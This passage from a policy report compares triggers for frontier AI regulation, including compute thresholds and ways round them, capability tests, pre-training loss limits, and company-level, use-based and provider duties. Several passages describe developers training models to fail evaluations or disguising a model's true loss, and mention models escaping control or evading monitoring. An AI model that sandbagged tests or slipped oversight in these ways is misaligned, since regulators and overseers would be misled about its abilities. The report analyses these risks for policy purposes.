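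All three official estimates in the table are lower than that. The result held up when tested within one model, but other models gave results outside its range. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the better approach of running the same scenarios through five models to learn why their results differed. The National Academies committee likewise recommends comparing several economic models, and reviewing assessments regularly because results can change substantially in less than a decade.

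Disclosure alone did little to correct the accounting for ethanol. Searchinger and colleagues note that many earlier studies acknowledged land-use change but left it out because it was hard to quantify. Wang and Haq (2008) replied in *Letter to Science* that analysts had been exploring the issue since the early 1990s. Specialists therefore knew about the omission for over a decade, yet the favourable totals stayed in use. Disclosure has worked better for electricity because companies must publish a second figure, not just a caveat. Anyone can compare the location-based and market-based figures to see how much depends on contracts, though a company can still use the lower one to claim progress.

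### Routes around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways a developer could get more capability while staying under a training threshold. They wrote when President Biden's executive order was the main American rule, and later laws have closed some of the gaps.

| Route | Their proposed fix | Position under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of a smaller model | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | The EU and the American states already count a developer's own fine-tuning |
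| Learning from an existing model | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | The EU leaves out the training of a teacher used for distillation. California's law doesn't mention it |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | Lower the threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the US, and to a tenth of that in the EU | The EU counts both rounds of training, and California probably does, but neither adjusts for the compute saved |
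| Heavy inference | Convert unusually high inference into training compute | Not counted, though the European Commission can designate a model individually |

The 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model, which they took to be a 2 per cent fall in its loss:

increase in compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 = 14.4 per cent

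The proposal would ignore fine-tuning below the cut-off because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But with a cut-off, a small difference in fine-tuning can decide whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, fine-tuning with 14 per cent more compute would bring the true total to 1.03 × 10^26, yet the model would stay below the American threshold under this proposal, while fine-tuning with 16 per cent more would put it above. The paper also cites a method that greatly improved some abilities with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original compute, which the cut-off would miss. Counting all fine-tuning, as current laws do, avoids the problem at the cut-off, but that method would still add almost nothing to the total.

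The tenfold adjustment for learning from another model looks too large as a general rule. It rests partly on examples of student models with about a tenth of their teacher's parameters, but such models didn't necessarily need only a tenth of the training compute. In Pistillo and Villalobos's comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would justify an American threshold of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for distilled models instead of 10^25. The savings vary so much between techniques that any fixed factor will be unfair to some developers and too generous to others.

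Covering every student of a regulated teacher is simpler and deals with a case that compute totals miss. A developer could train a large model, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. But regulators would have to know the large model exists. Under SB 53 the developer would have duties for an unreleased model above 10^26 FLOP, but only the developer can see that the model has passed that threshold.

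### Telling evasion from efficiency

Pistillo and Villalobos call these loopholes "potential" and don't report any developer using one to escape regulation. A model that falls below a threshold isn't by itself evidence of evasion, because developers have always wanted to get more from each chip. Evasion means that the developer would have chosen differently without the rule, and no one can determine that from a training record.

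It is hard to tell whether a developer has deliberately stayed under a threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro finished pre-training just under the European one. DeepSeek may have stopped there to avoid regulation, but it also published the parameter and token counts that show how close it came. Anthropic's low compute totals look less like evasion, because Anthropic proposed a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models, which a company trying to escape the law would be unlikely to do.

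Costs can help a regulator tell evasion from better algorithms, which save a developer money whatever the law is, whereas evasion usually costs something. If a company with hundreds of millions of users trained a small model and then spent far more on inference than a larger model would have needed, it would raise its total costs and reduce only the training compute counted under the rule. A regulator would have good reason to ask why, though there might be an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of chips suited to training.

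A regulator could also look for avoidance across many models, much as economists detect tax avoidance by checking whether reported incomes cluster just below a threshold. If developers were avoiding the 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP thresholds, training totals should cluster just below them and thin out above. This test needs accurate totals from developers on both sides of a threshold, but those below it generally don't have to report theirs. Outside estimates are too rough to replace reported totals, because an error of 30 per cent would blur any cluster.

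The proposed rule for the fuel credit includes an anti-abuse provision, so tax authorities don't rely on detecting a pattern first. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold works similarly because it requires no proof of intent. The American states lack this power.

### Safeguards that AI rules have and lack

The European Commission's guidance on what to count as training compute is the closest thing AI has to a product category rule. The American states' shared definition is looser, so two honest developers can calculate different totals under it for the same model.

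Outside review, whether by Illinois's future auditors or by the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly applies to companies that the law already covers or that volunteer for it. None of the state laws requires an outsider to check the compute total of a developer that believes it is exempt. Reviewers therefore come in after the decision about what to exclude, which LCA calls the cut-off, even though that decision most needs review.

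AI companies are also not subject to any rule like ISO's on public comparisons. They regularly publish charts that show a new model beating its rivals, but the scaffold experiments showed that the choice of software and token budget can change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to disclose the scaffold whenever they compare agents. An equal-boundary rule would go further and require companies to give each model the same tools and budget, or state clearly that these differed.

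The Commission accepts a margin of error in a provider's compute total, but it doesn't require the provider to show whether a different reading of the counting rules would change its regulatory status. A provider could show this in a few lines by reporting its total with and without the compute used for synthetic data, teacher-model training and abandoned runs. Regulators would then see which models' status depends on a disputed choice. These figures would also disclose what was excluded, which a European provider now explains only to the Commission, and only if it has to notify.

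The National Academies committee also wants governments to check, before adopting a fuel rule, that its overall effect is likely to reduce emissions. New York's new office could do a similar check for AI after the fact, in the state's yearly reports due from 2028. It could ask developers whether the threshold had led them to train smaller models, move spending from training to inference or keep a large model private, and compare their answers with their purchases of computing power.

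## Other places to draw the boundary

Lawmakers who think a training compute total leaves out too much can add to it or choose a different trigger. They could count inference compute, test what a model can do, or measure how well it predicts text. They could also look at the company's size, how the product is used, or the service that runs it. An alternative is useful only if it catches risks that training compute misses. It also matters whether outsiders can check the measure, how companies could get around it, and who would bear the cost.

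### Counting inference

The obvious way to count inference is to add it to the training total, but this works badly. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters, using 10^24 FLOP. If its chat assistant processes 100 trillion tokens for customers, inference adds

2 × 50 billion × 100 trillion = 10^25 FLOP

and the model crosses the European threshold because it is popular. A criminal who runs the same weights for a billion tokens on one target adds only 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of a per cent of the training total.

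Ord's rule of thumb avoids this problem because it uses the inference spent on each task. Written in FLOP, it is

effective compute = training compute × (inference per task ÷ usual inference per task)^0.7

The theory of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, which treats reasoning as a search through a network of skills, gives some support to a rule of this form. It reproduces the common finding that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. But in this theory the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability, so no single exponent will suit every case. In the studies Ord cites, the exponent ranges from 0.5 to 1.

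Suppose a hypothetical Model A took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and gives answers of the usual length. A hypothetical Model B took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its users run a thousand times the usual amount of inference on each task.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Model B | 9.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
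| Model B, if the "usual" amount is ten times higher | 3 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

Model B exceeds 10^26 in three of its six results. A regulator would have to choose both the exponent and the usual amount largely by judgement, and the usual amount changes whenever developers release models that reason for longer.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the figure. Only the party running a model knows how much inference it uses, and when the weights have been downloaded, that party may be a criminal. A developer could also set a low default limit on inference and let customers write a program that repeatedly requests more. Ord's main objection is that compute thresholds regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses, and a total that changes with each user's budget would depend on the use.

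Ord therefore suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP for models in general and adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover Model B as soon as its developer trained it to reason at length, regardless of how much inference compute its users later used. An evaluator with access to a model could check whether it benefits from more inference by raising the token limit and seeing whether its scores rise.

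Developers now routinely train models to reason, so the lower figure would soon become the main one. At the rough price used earlier for older chips, 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so the rules would cover some universities and small start-ups. A developer could also publish a model without the reasoning training and let someone else add it, probably with far less compute than would trigger the European one-third rule. Ord concedes that the scheme is more complex and has "fewer bright lines".

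### Testing what a model can do

A rule can instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability, regardless of whether the ability came from efficient training, a teacher model or long reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

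The rule would have to state the task, the tools, the scaffolds, the token limit and the number of attempts. A token limit alone isn't enough. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a test in which METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. It isn't clear how many tokens o3 typically used or where its performance levelled off, so the result doesn't show whether a larger limit would have helped.

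The number of attempts matters because a few failures prove little. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, then

chance of no success in 10 attempts = 0.95^10 = 60%

chance of no success in 59 attempts = 0.95^59 = 5%

A regulator who wants to rule out a 5 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence therefore needs 59 failures in a row. At AISI's average of $10 for a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens, that costs about $600 per scaffold. Ruling out a 1 per cent success rate takes 299 failures in a row and costs about $3,000. The computing is cheap, and most of the money would go on building realistic tests and paying the people who run them.

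A test result also goes out of date, since somebody may write a better scaffold a month later. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports on a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Repeated tests work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it after a bad result, but if the weights are already public, a bad result can only serve as a warning.

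A developer could game the tests by supplying a weak scaffold or by training its model to fail test-like tasks. Evaluators can guard against this if they are allowed to choose their own scaffolds and fine-tune the model to see whether the ability comes back. Providing this access would be expensive for smaller developers. Tests also can't be run until the weights exist, so their results can't be used to require a company to have protections for the weights in place beforehand.

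### Limiting pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies between compute and test results. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its pre-training loss is

loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the token that came next)

measured on text that the model hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers also express this as a perplexity of 8, since the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

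*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Developers would agree on "common limits", defined by perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

Better algorithms and better data improve a model's loss, but a count of operations doesn't capture them. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to compute for this reason. OpenAI's figures show how much a compute count might miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about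 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures Kaplan used, which compare loss with scores on a capability index.

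| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than pre-training. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

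Checking reported losses would take some work because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own private code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' loss curves fall, but not the loss values themselves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text.

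A developer facing a limit on loss would want its model's loss to look worse than it is, whereas the usual temptation with benchmarks is to make results look better. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability and −ln(0) is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks unless they could read the training code and data and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be hard to call gaming, such as when a developer had switched to a different training objective.

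Larsen and colleagues also worry that discoveries could pile up unused while a limit is in force, and that capabilities could then jump if the limit were lifted or one company broke it. They still favour the proposal, preferably with a limit on algorithmic progress as well, because even a temporary delay provides extra time. A regulatory trigger based on loss would measure pre-training better than one based on compute, but its boundary would be narrower than Europe's current one, which includes reinforcement learning. Like a compute total, it would leave out inference and scaffolding.

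### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies rather than models, triggered by something such as a company's spending on AI research. A company that does eight training runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP uses 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but none of its models reaches the American threshold. A company-level rule would cover all eight models, the experiments behind them, and any large model the company keeps private.

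Auditors already check companies' accounts, so outsiders have a starting point. They would still have to divide shared costs, because the same data centre may serve customers and train models at different times. A company could exploit this by recording research as a cost of running its product, or by paying a separate firm to do the research. A law can reduce the risk from outsourcing by counting affiliates' costs, as SB 53 does with their revenue.

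Revenue is harder to disguise than research spending, but it is a worse guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year and sells nothing would escape SB 53's heavier duties. A company with large sales and one modest model could afford to comply but might pose little danger, which is a reason to combine revenue with some test of the model.

Rich companies would bear most of the cost, which makes this approach attractive to people who worry about start-ups. David Sacks opposes Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but he wrote that some of the ideas in the company's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

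A spending threshold can miss a small firm that distils a strong model or builds a dangerous agent without spending much. It also goes out of date, much as a compute threshold does, because training gets cheaper and a fixed sum buys more capability each year.

### Regulating uses

Rules about use apply according to where people use a model, regardless of how it was trained. If an electricity company gives an agent control of its switches, a rule for that sector can require tests and a human supervisor whether the model took 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP to train. The EU's AI Act already has requirements of this kind for listed uses such as recruitment, and under the Act the Commission takes the number of business users into account when it considers whether to designate a model.

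A regulator can easily inspect a hospital or a power company and can ask a developer for its user numbers. Private use is much harder to detect, and someone planning an attack won't declare it. Companies can also keep a product off the list by describing it differently, such as by selling a medical adviser as a general assistant. If the rule counts business users, companies can lower the count by serving many small customers through one reseller.

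Use-based rules place most of the compliance burden on the organisations that deploy AI, some of which know little about the underlying model. They spare developers unnecessary duties when their models do harmless work. These rules suit frequent harms in known settings but do little about an attack that a single customer can carry out.

Liability also depends on how a system is used, because a court looks at what happened and who was careless. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and both think liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Liability works least well for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

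### Duties on those who run models

A company that supplies computing power often sits between the developer and the user. A law could require cloud providers and model services to identify their large customers, keep records and cut off dangerous activity. Ansari sorted twenty such mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how ready each one is.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology that is in commercial use at a major provider. This rating covers only whether the technology exists, and a provider might still have a lot of work to do before a regulator could rely on it. Ansari finds that the rating holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs models itself.

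Open-weight models are the other large gap. Ansari's ratings come from commercial providers, and a person who runs a model on their own hardware doesn't need a provider. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls built into a model, although controls on an outside platform may remain in place.

Inference volume alone is a poor sign of danger. Suppose a provider must report any customer that uses more than 10^21 FLOP of inference in a day. At V4-Pro's 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, that is about 10 billion tokens, enough for 200 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each or 10 million customer-service answers of a thousand tokens each. The attacker could stay far below the limit by making 10 attempts through each of 20 accounts, while the customer-service firm would have no reason to split its usage.

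To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at what its customers are doing. A provider that runs the model can see the requests, but a regulator would mostly have to trust the provider's records. Monitoring customers intrudes on privacy far more than checking a training run does, and much of that intrusion would fall on honest customers. But it is one of the few measures that could stop the firm described at the start of this report, which uses hundreds of copies of a model to search for security holes, if that firm rents its computing power.

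### Proposals that combine triggers

Several recent American proposals draw more than one boundary. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains in more detail:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
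2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block both releases and internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access much like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

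The risk assessments would begin long before release, and the tests would depend on the model's capability. The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. This would restrict only that use of the model inside the company. All five principles still need a definition of a frontier model.

Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a published model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. The exact figures depend heavily on the forecast's assumptions, but a rule that covers only the newest AI model would still let the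 previous one do the same work.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, is narrower than Amodei's later principles. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports thresholds of 10^25 FLOP of compute and $500 million in revenue. The bill has a separate test for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

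Under Anthropic's proposal, as described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The judge could suspend the model for 45 days. Independent evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would justify an order only if the government could show that something far worse was about to happen.

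Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and developers pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Life cycle assessment (LCA) has the same "hired gun" problem.

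Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned existing ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what it contains. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei has since admitted that this part was too broad and now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

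Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait. Like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended for tests, a ban on precursors acts before a model reaches the feared level. It would also apply to models trained so efficiently that they fall below every compute threshold.

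However, a developer often can't know which traits a model will have until after training it. TechSpot reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison, so each trait would need a test as precise as the ones described above. Reason objects, as its article's title indicates, that the list already describes existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

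### The case for a cheap first filter

All of these alternatives need a way to decide whom to examine first. Hugging Face held more than 900,000 models in March 2025. If a proper test cost $100,000, testing them all would cost more than $90 billion, mostly spent on models that couldn't hurt anyone. A compute threshold excludes nearly all of them with simple arithmetic.

Heim and Koessler's point about timing also counts against the alternatives. Before a large training run begins, a company can estimate how much compute the run will use, but it has no test results or user numbers and can only forecast the loss. With a compute threshold, the company knows in advance whether a law applies, which matters a great deal when penalties are heavy. It can also prepare its security before there are any weights to steal.

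Regulators can also use training compute to learn something about the stages it leaves out. AISI's hacking tests and the comparison of the two gpt-oss models suggested that more capable models make better use of extra inference on hard tasks. If inference and scaffolding mostly multiply the capability a model gained in training, a filter based on training compute will identify many of the models for which they matter most.

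If the threshold misses too much, legislators can lower it. At the rough price used earlier, a model at 10^24 FLOP costs $2.2 million to train, and a $100,000 test would add less than 5 per cent. At 10^23 FLOP, the same test would add 45 per cent. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, most companies that can train such a model could therefore afford the test, and those whose models prove harmless would need to do nothing more. Even critics of current thresholds tend to keep them as a first screen. Ansari, for example, calls them insufficient but considers them useful and necessary for this purpose.

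This argument depends on good models continuing to need a lot of training compute. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that laws were treating larger pre-training runs as the path to better AI just as companies were turning to inference. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then. Lowering the compute threshold also can't help with an agent whose danger comes mainly from the passwords and tools its owner has given it.

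| Alternative | Risk it catches that training compute misses | Can an outsider check it? | How to get round it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training total adjusted for inference per task | Small models run at great length | Only with the operator's records | Split tasks, or leave customers to add the inference | Developers and heavy users |
| Lower threshold for models trained to reason | Small models that can use heavy inference | Yes, by testing at several token limits | Leave the reasoning training to a modifier | More small developers and universities |
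| Repeated capability tests | Efficient training, distillation, and the inference and scaffolds included in the test | Yes, with enough access to the model | Weak scaffolds, or training to fail the test | Developers, especially small ones |
| Limit on pre-training loss | Better algorithms and data | Yes, with shared test text and an audit | Make the loss look worse, or shift to reinforcement learning | The few leading developers |
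| Company spending or revenue | Private models, experiments and many medium-sized runs | Mostly, from audited accounts | Reclassify costs or use outside firms | Large companies |
| Use, sector or number of users | Dangerous permissions and mass-market harm | Yes for known deployers, rarely for private use | Relabel the product or sell through resellers | Deployers and popular services |
| Duties on those who run models | Misuse and long agent runs on rented computers | Partly, from providers' records | Several accounts, or downloaded weights | Providers, and customers who lose privacy |
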